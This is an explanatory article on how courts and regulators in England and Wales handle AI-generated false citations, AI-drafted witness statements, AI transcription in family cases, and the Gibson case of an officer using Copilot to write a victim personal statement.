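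A supervisor usually knows less than the junior about where a citation came from. In *Cork v Smith*, the senior solicitors did not know that AI was involved at all. Under the Upper Tribunal's approach, not knowing is a poor excuse, because supervisors are supposed to warn their staff about AI and check their work.

The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies' decisions. Lawyers must now confirm in a statement of truth that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. Anyone who signs the statement when the authorities are false should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

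### The powers and their tests

Sharp and Johnson said that a court deciding how to respond should consider, among other things, how the false material came before it, how much time and money other people spent because of it, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

A judge can publicly criticise anyone without applying a formal test. In *Ayinde* the judges thought criticism alone would rarely be enough when a lawyer had cited false material. Mullen's reprimand in *Cork v Smith* is consistent with that view, because Pinsent Masons had already reported itself to its regulator.

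A costs order makes one side pay some or all of the other's legal costs. The loser normally pays, but the judge can adjust the amount to reflect how each side behaved. These orders apply to the parties, including litigants in person. An ordinary costs order can therefore make an innocent client pay for a false citation that was their lawyer's fault.

A wasted costs order avoids this by making the lawyer pay. The court asks three questions, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* in 1994:

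1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. Did this cause a party to incur unnecessary costs?
3. Is it just, in all the circumstances, to make the lawyer pay some or all of them?

A court can make a wasted costs order against a lawyer whose improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused another party unnecessary costs. Citing fake cases will usually meet the conduct test. The lawyer can be ordered to pay only the costs that the conduct caused, so the order compensates the other side and is not a fine. The court must give the lawyer a chance to respond before making the order.

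A court can also strike out a claim or appeal. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, decided in May 2025, a former solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 nonexistent cases. The regulator pointed this out well before the hearing, but he did not withdraw or explain them. Mr Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process.

A court can refer a lawyer to a regulator without proof of dishonesty. Any lawyer who puts a false citation before a court has probably broken a professional rule, so the High Court considers a referral likely to be appropriate, whether or not AI was involved.

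Contempt is much harder to establish. A person who puts false material before a court, intending the court to treat it as genuine, may be in contempt if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Carelessness is not enough. The judge first considers whether there may have been a contempt, and then whether proceedings are worthwhile. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

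The test depends on what the person believed, so someone who did not know that chatbots invent cases has a defence, even if they ought to have known. In *MS (Bangladesh)* [2025] UKUT 305 (IAC), a barrister had used ChatGPT to draft grounds of appeal that cited a nonexistent case. Charlotte Hill reports in the Law Gazette that he argued he was a "victim" of AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Barrister referred to Bar Standards Board for using false AI-derived precedent* reports that the Upper Tribunal found he had "directly attempted to mislead" it. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* reports that the tribunal still ruled out contempt and a police referral because he had not acted deliberately. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, explains that he probably did not understand ChatGPT's limits until he had read *Ayinde* and taken further training.

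The two findings are consistent because the professional rules also forbid misleading a court recklessly, which is easier to establish than contempt. The barrister's defence of never having heard of hallucinations will become less believable with time. A lawyer who offers it in 2027 will have to explain how they missed two years of warnings.

The police become involved only in the most serious cases. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice is the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Sharp and Johnson knew of one barrister who had gone to prison over a fake authority, in a case that did not involve AI. He had got another person to put the authority before the court, and was sentenced to 12 months.

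### One mistake by a solicitor and by a litigant in person

Suppose a trainee asks a chatbot for help with a skeleton argument, and it supplies two cases that don't exist. The trainee's supervising solicitor files the document without checking it. The other side's lawyer, who charges £250 an hour, spends ten hours on it before finding that the cases are fake. The lawyer would have spent three of those hours answering the argument anyway, so the false citations wasted seven hours, or £1,750.

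The right-hand column shows what changes if a litigant in person files the same document after getting the cases from a chatbot.

| Power | Solicitor | Litigant in person |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Likely | Possible, probably in milder terms |
| Ordinary costs order | The client may have to pay the £1,750 | The litigant may have to pay the £1,750 |
| Wasted costs order | The solicitor or firm may have to pay the £1,750 | Unavailable |
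| Hamid hearing | Possible, with questions about the trainee's supervision | Unavailable |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely | Unavailable |
| Striking out | Unlikely if the solicitor withdraws the cases promptly | Unlikely on the same condition |
| Contempt of court | No, if the solicitor believed the cases were real | No, if the litigant believed the cases were real |
| Referral to the police | No, without a deliberate deception | No, without a deliberate deception |

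The other side would recover the £1,750 only once, so a judge would decide whether the client or the solicitor pays it. On these facts the solicitor should pay, since the client did nothing wrong.

The court's response depends heavily on what the solicitor does after the other side writes to say that the cases do not exist. A solicitor who still relies on them at the hearing will find it difficult to claim an honest belief that they are real, and contempt becomes possible. If the solicitor instead withdraws them that afternoon and offers to pay, the court may see no need for a Hamid hearing.

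The main risk for the litigant is financial. In the 2025 case that Leathes Prior described, the claimant had to pay 75% of the defendants' reasonable costs. In small claims, litigants normally face this risk only if they behave unreasonably. If the litigant has no money, the opponent bears the loss even if the judge orders the litigant to pay.

Litigants can also be in contempt, but it is often hard to prove what they knew. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, a 2025 case about a Danish debt of more than €5.8 million, people representing themselves relied on a summary of a nonexistent Court of Appeal ruling. They said it came from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings. He doubted that any judge could be sure they had known it was fake, and nobody could force them to reveal who had supplied it.

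Other litigants plainly did not know that their citations were false. In a 2023 tax appeal, Mrs Harber cited nine nonexistent tribunal decisions, which she said a friend in a solicitor's office had given her. She asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal explained that those cases were on free public websites, which she had never heard of.

### What the regulators have done

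The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, though some concerned supervision or confidentiality rather than false citations. In June, the SRA expanded its supervision guidance to cover AI, the New Law Journal reports. On 17 August it published a formal warning, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which states that relying on an AI's output would not be a suitable defence for citing fake cases. Solicitors who ignore the warning risk disciplinary action.

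The case of Kumar, the foreign lawyer, ended eight days later. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) shows how he had made his position worse. The SRA had brought proceedings over his conviction for employing someone with no right to work in the UK. On 12 March 2026 he filed a defence prepared with AI. The SRA's barrister found errors in its citations on 8 April, and the SRA referred Kumar to *Ayinde* the same day. On 9 April he sent an email to correct the errors, but he had used AI for that too, and it contained new ones.

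The four authorities the tribunal discusses in detail are all real, although the tribunal, like Lee, refers in its summary to nonexistent cases. Kumar had given wrong references for two and cited the other two for points they do not support. His email also attributed words to real judgments that do not contain them. He therefore lost his registration over misused cases and invented quotations, which many lawyers might consider less serious than inventing a judgment.

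The tribunal was severe with Kumar because he had repeated his mistake. It gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that he did so after the SRA had explained it to him. A lawyer who cited one fake case and promptly admitted it would probably fare much better. The tribunal accepted that mistakes happen, and did not treat mistyped references as misconduct. Its own judgment gives two different numbers for *SRA v James*, one of the cases Kumar had cited wrongly.

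Kumar argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was a foreign lawyer, was not practising at the time and was defending only himself. The tribunal rejected these arguments. It saw no difference in principle between sending false material to a court, a disciplinary tribunal or a regulator. The SRA's own barrister had suggested that the absence of a client should count in Kumar's favour, but the tribunal disagreed because Kumar himself stood to benefit.

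The courts referred both Forey and the barrister in *MS (Bangladesh)* to the Bar Standards Board. In 2026 a non-practising barrister reported herself to the Board after citing four nonexistent cases in a dispute about the welfare of four children, according to Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*. She had acted first as the mother's lay advocate and then as a litigant in person. The judge named her in his ruling despite her objections.

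Discipline is usually slow because, when a court refers a lawyer, the regulator must investigate and then decide whether to prosecute. Kumar's case took just five months from the false citations to the ruling, but only because he was already before the tribunal when he made them.

### Whether penalties deter

The tribunal in *Kumar* quoted an older judgment that a penalty should deter "any other solicitor tempted to act in the same way". The evidence that penalties deter false citations is weak. The Upper Tribunal noticed "a considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, just after *Ayinde* received wide publicity, and Lee's list has grown quickly since.

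But the increase does not show that the warnings failed. More people were using AI, and because of *Ayinde*, judges and opponents knew to look for fake cases. Without the judgment, the numbers might have risen further.

Comparing lawyers with litigants in person is more informative, because the threats in *Ayinde* were aimed at lawyers. If the threats worked, lawyers should account for a smaller share of later cases, as they do in Lee's list. Lawyers were responsible for 10 of his first 38 entries (26%) and eight of the next 62 (13%). The share for litigants in person rose from 55% to 69%.

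The change may have other causes. If litigants took up chatbots faster than lawyers did, the lawyers' share would fall even if they were as careless as before. Lee may also have sorted the early entries differently, and his first 38 do not correspond to the period before *Ayinde*. Some lawyers may have become more careful because they learned from the judgment that AI invents cases, rather than because it frightened them.

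A penalty for citing fake cases does not deter someone who believes their cases are real, so it can only work by making people check. It did not make Kumar check, and he sent his second set of errors the day after the SRA had pointed him to *Ayinde*. Most litigants in person are even harder to reach, since they may go to court only once and have little reason to read about other people's cases.

Firms and supervisors seem more likely to respond, because they appear in court repeatedly and have reputations to protect. Before *Ayinde*, Haringey Law Centre did not check the cases that barristers cited in its clients' documents. Its chief executive has since told all his colleagues to check every one.

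## Witness statements written by AI

A witness statement can give the witness's own account even if someone else typed it. Dolan and Hill point out that no rule requires witnesses to draft their own statements. Police officers often write them from what a witness says, sometimes over the phone, and then read them back. Lawyers also help with drafts, and may suggest that the witness address a relevant event missing from the draft.

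Dolan and Hill list the conditions that a proper statement must meet:

- It accurately reflects the witness's own evidence, free of anyone else's influence.
- It gives only the witness's factual account.
- It contains no argument, and no opinions that the court has not authorised.
- The witness has read it or heard it read aloud.
- The witness has adopted it as true by signing it.
- It includes the required declaration of truth.

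The signature and the declaration are there on the page for anyone to see. Influence is not, and AI makes it harder to detect.

In the civil courts, a statement should be in the witness's own words as far as possible. The White Book, a standard guide to civil procedure, concludes that this "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI" in drafting, as the Northern Ireland law firm Tughans notes in *AI in employment disputes*. Because this is hedged commentary on the rules, it does not amount to a ban.

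A stricter set of rules, Practice Direction 57AC, covers trial statements in the High Court's business and property cases. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* notes that the rules also require witnesses to confirm that they understand their duty to the court. According to NIPC Law's *Preparing Witness Statements for Use in Trials in IP Actions* (2022), the working group behind the reform worried that taking witnesses through repeated drafts could corrupt their memory. Redrafting by a solicitor is slow and expensive, which somewhat limits the number of drafts. A chatbot can produce ten in an evening, and the witness may come to sincerely remember something that first appeared in one of them.

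### *JD Wetherspoon v Harris*

Lawyers were writing arguments into witness statements long before chatbots existed. In one case, the pub company JD Wetherspoon alleged that its agent had dishonestly acted for someone else when finding properties that the company might have wanted. Three of the defendant companies relied on a statement from Mr Goldberger, who had not been involved in the transaction at the time, according to Local Government Lawyer.

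Most of his statement retold events from documents, commented on them, argued the companies' case and gave his views on the commercial property market. In *JD Wetherspoon Plc v Harris and Others* (Etherton, 2013), the judge called those parts "an abuse". He struck out all but six of the 231 paragraphs, Littleton Chambers reports. (Dolan and Hill attribute the judgment to Mr Justice Briggs, but it was by Sir Terence Etherton, then head of the Chancery Division.)

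Etherton relied on the rule that a witness statement contains the evidence its author "would be allowed to give orally". Whether or not what he wrote was true, Goldberger could not have used oral evidence to narrate events he knew only from reading about them, argue like a barrister, or give expert opinions after the court had refused permission for expert evidence.

The rule is somewhat flexible. In *Witness evidence* (Lane, 2013), a barrister advises that a housing officer may describe a landlord's efforts to stop antisocial behaviour even if the officer did not write the letters or attend the meetings. But anyone who uploads a folder of emails to a chatbot and asks for a witness statement is likely to get one similar to Goldberger's.

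### From transcription to invented facts

How much AI help is acceptable depends on how it affects the witness's account. For example, the tenant with the broken heating might say this into her phone: "My son had a cough. The heating went off on the 3rd. I rang the landlord, I think the next day. He fixed it on the 20th."

| Use of AI | What it might do to her account | What could be wrong with the statement |
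|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Write "the 23rd" because the recording is unclear | It is inaccurate |
| Translation | Leave out "I think" | It is inaccurate, and she may be unable to read it |
| Correcting grammar | Change "went off" to "stopped working" | Usually nothing, though the words are slightly less hers |
| Reordering | Move the cough to the end, as if the cold had caused it | It is misleading, though every sentence is true |
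| Adding emphasis | Write "We endured seventeen days of bitter cold" | It is argument |
| Supplying facts | Add that the flat fell to 9°C | It is not her evidence, even if the figure happens to be right |

A witness can catch most of the changes AI makes to her statement by reading the draft carefully, so it is important that she does. However, a witness who needs a translation may not be able to check it. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* describes a case in which a tribunal knew that a Greek-speaking claimant had used AI to generate her statement. The tribunal recalled her to give evidence in Greek through a translator, and was satisfied that this had tested her account adequately. In *AA v SOSHD*, an immigration case covered by Lee (2026), the First-tier Tribunal also had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated.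 If the original of a translated document is kept, the other side can commission its own translation.

Reordering and emphasis can make a true statement improper. In the *Gibson* case, a police officer had Copilot write a statement based on what the victim had really said, and the Court of Appeal still condemned it. The tenant's statement is also correct about the seventeen days, but it uses the words "endured" and "bitter", which she never said, to persuade the judge.

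A chatbot that prompts a witness for more facts is harder to judge. In *Warrener-Iglesias v Coretech Security Services*, an employment tribunal thought that a claimant might have included some material only because "ChatGPT knows what boxes need to be ticked". It declined to penalise him, since a solicitor taking instructions would have prompted him in much the same way. That seems right if the chatbot prompts a tenant with a question, such as "When did you tell the landlord?" If it writes "I told my landlord the same day" and leaves the tenant to correct it, it has suggested the answer. Which of these happened would be clear from a chat log but not from the finished statement.

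### Why polish makes credibility harder to judge

In a civil trial, a witness's written statement normally replaces the answers they would have given to their own side's questions. The judge therefore first hears the witness at length when the other side challenges their account. According to NIPC Law, the working group behind the stricter rules thought this put witnesses on the defensive from the start.

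Small imperfections in a witness statement help the judge. A tenant who writes "I think the next day" shows that she is unsure of the date and careful enough to admit it. If a chatbot changes this to "I notified the landlord on 4 January", the other side's barrister will ask how she can be so certain. She will say that she can't, and will seem to have changed her story even though she is honest. The same tidying helps a dishonest witness, who no longer needs any skill to produce fluent, confident text.

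Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) raises the question of whether witnesses who have relied heavily on AI understand their statements and stand by them. The Law Gazette reports that the employment claimant whose spoken arguments were much vaguer than her documents used ChatGPT to write her statement and then added her own details. The order matters because she was fitting her memories into a story that already existed, whereas someone who writes her own account and has it corrected at least starts with what she remembers.

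Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* raises the concern that, if AI-written statements became common, people who wrote honestly in their own words might lose out to people whose AI-written statements were more persuasive. It also points out in AI's favour that word processors already suggest phrases, that lawyers already help clients with their wording, and that AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education to explain what happened to them.

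The comparison with lawyers is partly fair, and Goldberger's statement shows that human help can be worse than a grammar check. But a solicitor can lose their career for changing a client's evidence, and a litigant who relies only on a chatbot has no helper who faces that risk.

### The civil, family and tribunal cases

Few judgments outside the criminal courts deal with AI-written witness statements. The main ones from the civil and family courts of England and Wales in 2026 are *Godwin v Godwin* and *M v F*.

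*Godwin v Godwin* [2026] EWHC 923 (Ch), decided in April, was a dispute over a burial in which neither side had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their statements that a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT, had given them "limited assistance" with grammar, spelling and presentation. Both claimed to have written their own first drafts, and said that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

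Judge Klein was not convinced. He saw no good reason for the witnesses to use ChatGPT when both could have used the spelling and grammar checker in their word processors. He also thought "digital assistant" an odd term for an AI tool in spoken English, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed it or that the defendant was trying to obscure what he had used. Nobody had given the judge the first drafts. He could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and treated the evidence of both with caution. He had already decided to treat the defendant's evidence this way for other reasons, and the use of ChatGPT reinforced that decision.

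Reed Smith concludes that once a witness has used AI, a court may be unable to distinguish cosmetic help from real influence. The missing drafts were a large part of the problem in *Godwin*. If the witnesses had kept and produced them, the judge could have compared the versions in a few minutes to check the claim that no word had changed.

*M v F* [2026] EWFC 22 was a fact-finding hearing, at which a family judge decides whether disputed events happened. According to Doughty Street Chambers, the judge was still unclear about how AI had helped with a witness's statement even after the other side had questioned the witness about it in detail, and was careful about how much weight to give the evidence.

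Employment tribunals have tended to look at what the AI text contributed. In *Warrener-Iglesias* the tribunal found that the most obviously AI-written passages were "mainly platitudes or bare assertions". It would have given these little weight from anyone, and gave them "still less" because they were not the claimant's own words. It accepted that the parts about his life and activities were his own material, put into more formal language. In *Whelan v Gensight* the tribunal told a claimant that he might have done much better to set out himself what he wanted to say.

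Tughans compares two cases from Northern Ireland that had very different results, though neither binds tribunals in England and Wales. In *Humphrey v Martin*, a woman representing herself admitted under cross-examination that AI had helped with "setting out" her evidence. The other side's barrister argued that her evidence should carry less weight. The tribunal disagreed, because she had adopted the statement as her evidence and nobody had raised a specific concern about its contents.

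In *Hegarty v NI Fire & Rescue Service*, the claimant had clear directions to stick to the facts but produced a statement that was a "confusing meld of fact, opinion and legal argument". It contained so few facts that more had to come out in cross-examination. The tribunal considered that the use of AI "immediately cast a shadow" over the statement. But it found the claimant's evidence unreliable throughout, so the AI may have made little difference to the result.

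*Godwin* and *Humphrey* are hard to reconcile completely. Judge Klein was cautious because the witnesses could not show that the words were theirs, while the tribunal in *Humphrey* wanted the opponent to identify something wrong with the words. The rules explain part of the difference. An order in *Godwin* required the statements to comply with Practice Direction 57AC and warned that the court might otherwise exclude them or give them less weight. The difference still matters a great deal to litigants, because almost nobody can prove that a sentence is their own a year after writing it unless they saved the draft.

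Commentators on these cases mention no finding that an AI had invented a fact. The inventions in the witness statement for the law firm IPS Law were nonexistent court cases, and case citations do not belong in a statement of facts. Invented facts are so hard to detect that the lack of findings does not show that chatbots rarely supply them.

The AI use in *Godwin* and *Humphrey* came to light because the witnesses revealed it. Doughty Street Chambers, in its article on *Godwin*, doubts that either software or people can reliably identify AI text without an admission, a record of the drafting or some obvious sign. A witness who mentions ChatGPT therefore currently risks an hour of hostile questions that they could probably avoid by not mentioning it. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council recommended in October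 that witnesses should have to declare their use of AI.

### Social workers' transcription tools

Transcription has drawn one of the year's more serious warnings, though it seems the most innocent use of AI in the table because the witness supplies all the words. In a lecture published in April by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the speaker said that family court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content" and named social workers' transcription tools as one source.

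AI transcription tools record a conversation, turn it into text and often summarise it. In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some of these tools put the integrity of documents in family cases at risk (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). Ellen Lefley, its deputy legal director, explained that when the sound is poor or there is a long silence, a language model helps to fill the gap with plausible text. This improves the transcript on average, but it also makes fabrication more likely.

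For example, a father might tell a social worker "I never leave him on his own" while a slamming door drowns out "never". If the transcription tool fills the gap with "sometimes", it turns a denial into an admission. The social worker, who has seen six families that week, may sign a statement based on the transcript, believing it to be true.

A recording would settle the argument, but it may no longer exist. Lefley said that such tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Some councils' arrangements allow longer. A leaflet for one tool, Beam Notes, gives a normal period of 30 to 60 days and says it can be longer. Even 60 days is short for a care case, in which a court decides whether to remove a child from home, because the legal target for completing these cases is 26 weeks.

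Lefley also described the opposite danger, known as the "liar's dividend". A parent who did make a damaging admission can claim that the AI invented it, knowing that nobody has the audio.

The warning is based on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. One social worker said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it, according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker caught that error before it reached the case notes, but other errors got through. One interviewee had seen wrong names on a child's file, and a passage about somebody's cat.

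Most of those interviewed liked the tools. One said that AI had halved their workload, and others had more time for the people they were helping. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the Institute, Parker (2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one of the tools last year, and that social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with people. She accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

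The study cannot settle that, because it was small, relied on what people remembered and chose to mention, and did not measure how often the transcripts were wrong. Hilborne's article also gives no example of a family case whose outcome depended on a false transcript. The comparison with ordinary notes slightly weakens Lefley's point about deleted audio, since a social worker with a notebook usually made no recording. But everyone in court knows that handwritten notes are selective. A transcript looks like a complete record of what the parent said, so a judge could easily trust it too much.

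The current safeguard is the social worker's own check, which took some of those interviewed a few minutes and others hours. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Institute found no agreement on how much checking the tools need or when it is appropriate to use them. One manager wanted to see whether the time saved would let social workers go from one home visit a day to two, which would leave less of that time for reading transcripts. In criminal cases, the police and the CPS have already stressed in their joint procedure that the original audio should be kept when AI transcribes it.

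## The police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement

In *R v Jerome Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, decided on 22 September, the Court of Appeal had the instructions that a police officer had typed into Microsoft Copilot, whereas the judge in *Godwin* had no first drafts and could not tell what ChatGPT had changed. According to Dolan and Hill, the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted the statement to focus on a knife offence, also feature "the abuse as a whole", and qualify for the "higher harm category". The officer also quoted the guideline that judges use and told Copilot to aim for "the highest sentence", with a text so "tear-jerking" that a judge would weep.

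Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm (really serious injury) under section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, threatening someone with a bladed article, and two offences of damaging property. The judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. When Gibson asked for permission to appeal against the sentence, one of his grounds was that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement (VPS) that a police officer had prepared with AI.

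### What a victim personal statement is for

Victims usually describe the crime itself to the police in an interview or a witness statement, which the prosecution uses to prove the offence. A victim personal statement (VPS) covers the crime's effects on them, such as a scar, a fear of going out alone, weeks of lost wages or a move to another town. Making one is optional, and a victim who does can usually choose to read it aloud in court or have someone else read it.

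The judge treats a VPS as evidence of the crime's effects. The defence sees it and can dispute it, if necessary by questioning the victim. Judges disregard any opinion the victim offers about the length of the sentence. The officer in *Gibson* wanted the statement to argue indirectly for a long sentence, which the victim could not have done openly.

A proper victim personal statement can be very moving. A woman who writes that she now sleeps with a chair against the bedroom door may well upset the judge, which is acceptable if it is true and she chose to mention it. The officer instead started with the reaction wanted from the judge and asked Copilot for words that would produce it.

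Gibson's guilty pleas probably made the written material more important, because without a trial the sentencing judge had not seen the victim give evidence or answer the defence's questions.

### How a harm category affects a sentence

Judges in England and Wales normally have to follow guidelines from the Sentencing Council, an independent public body. For most offences, the judge first decides how blameworthy the offender was and how much harm the offence caused, which sets a starting point and a range for the sentence. The judge then adjusts the sentence for things such as previous convictions or remorse, and reduces it by up to a third for an early guilty plea.

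Suppose a guideline has two harm categories, and an offender pleads guilty at the first opportunity. With made-up figures, the categories might look like this:

| | Lower harm | Higher harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 months | 24 months |
| Range | 6 to 18 months | 18 to 36 months |
| Starting point after a one-third reduction for the plea | 8 months | 16 months |

In the lower category, even a very upsetting statement would not normally take the sentence before the reduction above 18 months. But if the judge places the harm in the higher category because of the statement, the starting point doubles.

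Appeal judges also check these steps. In a case about an assault on an emergency worker, available on the legal database Casemine, they confirmed that the sentencing judge had chosen the right category and placed the offence properly within its range. The main dispute was over how much the judge had added to the sentence because of the victim's job.

The evidence used to decide the category varies by offence. For grievous bodily harm, the category depends mainly on how severe the injury is and how long it will last, which doctors can describe. For threats involving a weapon, serious alarm or distress can put the offence in the higher category, and the best evidence of distress usually comes from the victim. The officer asked Copilot to concentrate on the knife offence, so the officer may have had this higher category in mind.

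A judge normally works out which category fits the evidence, but the officer gave Copilot the category and had it write evidence to match. An officer could do this by hand, but would have to write the whole statement and would probably be more aware of inventing someone else's feelings.

### Why Gibson's sentence did not change

The Court of Appeal thought the statement read very much like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently noticed this too, and relied on only two details from it: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot had not invented these details and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so Gibson's challenge on this point failed.

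The court condemned the statement but changed nothing. An appeal against sentence is about whether the offender received the right punishment for what he did. If the judge ignored the improper material, a shorter sentence would have rewarded Gibson for the officer's misconduct without punishing the officer. Police disciplinary proceedings and, if the conduct was serious enough, a criminal prosecution are better ways to deal with the misconduct.

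The reasoning is weaker in assuming that a judge can set aside a text designed to cause tears. Judges often have to disregard things they have read, and this judge relied on two facts from the interview, which is good evidence of having done so. But people do not always notice what has influenced them. The fear of being killed is also strong evidence of distress, so the judge may have had enough for a severe sentence without Copilot's additions.

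An American court reached the opposite result eight days later, in a case where the sentencing judge had been much less sceptical. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v Horcasitas*, in which a man was sentenced for shooting another driver dead during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. At the sentencing hearing, the victim's family played an AI-generated video in which he appeared to forgive his killer, in words his sister had imagined. The judge praised the video, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, then sentenced the killer to ten and a half years.

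The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but set the sentence aside and ordered a new sentencing hearing. It could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but the judge had clearly relied on it. That was enough to make the hearing unfair, even though the defendant had not objected at the time and the invented message expressed forgiveness. The two decisions are consistent on this point, because the Arizona judge had relied on the part that AI had made possible, while Gibson's judge had relied on what the victim had told the police.

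The Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" and ruled that nobody in a criminal case should ever rely on a statement "prepared in this way". That phrase certainly covers a statement that an officer asked an AI to write for maximum effect on sentencing. It is less clear whether it also covers a neutral summary that an officer asks an AI to write from an uploaded interview, and that the victim then corrects and signs.

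Dolan and Hill read the judgment as criticising what the officer did to the evidence using AI, not AI itself. On that reading, a neutral AI summary might be acceptable if it met the usual conditions for a proper statement. A cautious prosecutor would probably still avoid one, because the defence could ask to see the instructions given to the AI and would look for any hint that the officer had wanted more than a summary.

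Dolan and Hill also argue that the warning applies in every kind of court, since nobody should use AI to write a witness's statement in order to influence a case. This is persuasive as a principle, but the warning may not be binding, because the court had already decided that the statement made no difference and so didn't need a rule about future statements to deal with Gibson's argument. Even so, few judges are likely to ignore the warning.

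The officer may also have harmed the victim's interests. The judge set aside nearly all of the statement meant to explain how the crime had affected her. If the officer had asked her and written down her answers, the judge could have given them full weight. If the defence had challenged the statement at the sentencing hearing, she might also have had to answer questions about phrases she had not chosen.

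### Why the statement was not clearly AI-fabricated

Copilot generated the statement, but it is harder to decide whether any of it was AI-fabricated, because the text drew on a real interview and the two facts that mattered were true. The Court of Appeal's finding about those two facts does not establish that all the other sentences were based on what the victim said.

Style is especially hard to separate from invention in a VPS because so much of it is about feelings. A different victim might tell the police, "He had a knife. I was scared. I haven't been sleeping well," and an officer might ask an AI to make this more powerful. If the AI writes "I was utterly terrified", it has exaggerated, although she might accept the phrase as a fair description. If it writes "I wake at three every night, certain that he is in the room", it has invented a time, a frequency and a fear. Those are factual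 claims, and they would be AI-fabricated even though they fit what she said.

The AI could also mislead the judge by leaving facts out. If the same woman had mentioned that she went back to work the following week, an AI told to make the judge weep would probably leave that out.

Showing the victim the draft would only partly help. She could remove the sentence about waking at three if it was false, but she might leave it in because a police officer had written it and she assumed such statements were meant to sound that way. Even if she read the whole statement and honestly agreed with it, it would be true but still improper, because the officer had chosen what she should emphasise and why.

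West Midlands Police had a much clearer case of AI-fabricated material, though in a report that was not court evidence. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), Copilot generated false references to crowd trouble that helped to justify a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv and contributed to chief constable Craig Guildford's early retirement in January.

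The main problem in *Gibson* was that the officer tried to influence the sentence, and disclosure would not have changed that either. If the prosecutor had told the judge that Copilot wrote the statement, the judge would have had another reason to be careful with it. The Arizona court took a similar view of the video. Everyone there knew that it was artificial, but the court held that this did not solve the problem, because the video still presented the sister's words as the victim's own.

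The officer's instructions make *Gibson* such a clear case. Without them, the judges would have had an overwritten statement that mostly matched an interview, which an officer could have explained as clumsy drafting. The judges might well have disliked the style and gone no further. An officer who wanted the same result today could give the AI a bland instruction and then repeatedly ask it to make the text "stronger", which would look much less damaging in a log.

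### The Derbyshire investigations

The officer in *Gibson* is no longer on frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases, according to Dolan and Hill, who do not name the officer or the force. Derbyshire Constabulary has separately been the focus of two investigations into police use of AI. News of the first came out in mid-June, when The Independent's *Police officer investigated over use of AI to ‘create evidence’* (13 June 2026) attributed the allegation to a Financial Times report. The second became widely known in October, when the BBC reported on an inquiry by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the most serious complaints against the police. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) summarises the BBC's report.

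| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is investigating | Derbyshire Constabulary | The IOPC |
| Who is under investigation | An officer whose role the force has not disclosed | A senior detective |
| Type of investigation | Criminal, for perverting the course of justice | Disciplinary, for gross misconduct |
| What the officer allegedly did | Used AI systems to create evidential material in a number of cases | Used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive information |
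| What had happened by the time of the report | The force had removed the officer from frontline duties and made no arrests | The detective had received a gross misconduct notice, with no finding |

None of this shows that either officer did anything wrong. A gross misconduct notice means that an officer is under investigation for something that could lead to dismissal if proven. Emily Barry, the IOPC's director of engagement, called the allegations "serious" and said it was right to investigate them independently.

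The reports do not identify either Derbyshire officer as the one in *Gibson*, or say whether the two investigations concern the same person. The first officer and the one in *Gibson* have both left frontline duties, but this is weak evidence that they are the same officer, because forces often reassign officers who face serious allegations.

In describing the June allegation, the force referred to creating "evidential material" and gave no details, so the material might be false, or it might be an AI-written version of things that witnesses really said. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) called it fake, although the force had not said so. The possible offence suggests something worse than carelessness, because it has to be deliberate, but Derbyshire said the investigation, which has to find out what the officer intended, was in its early stages.

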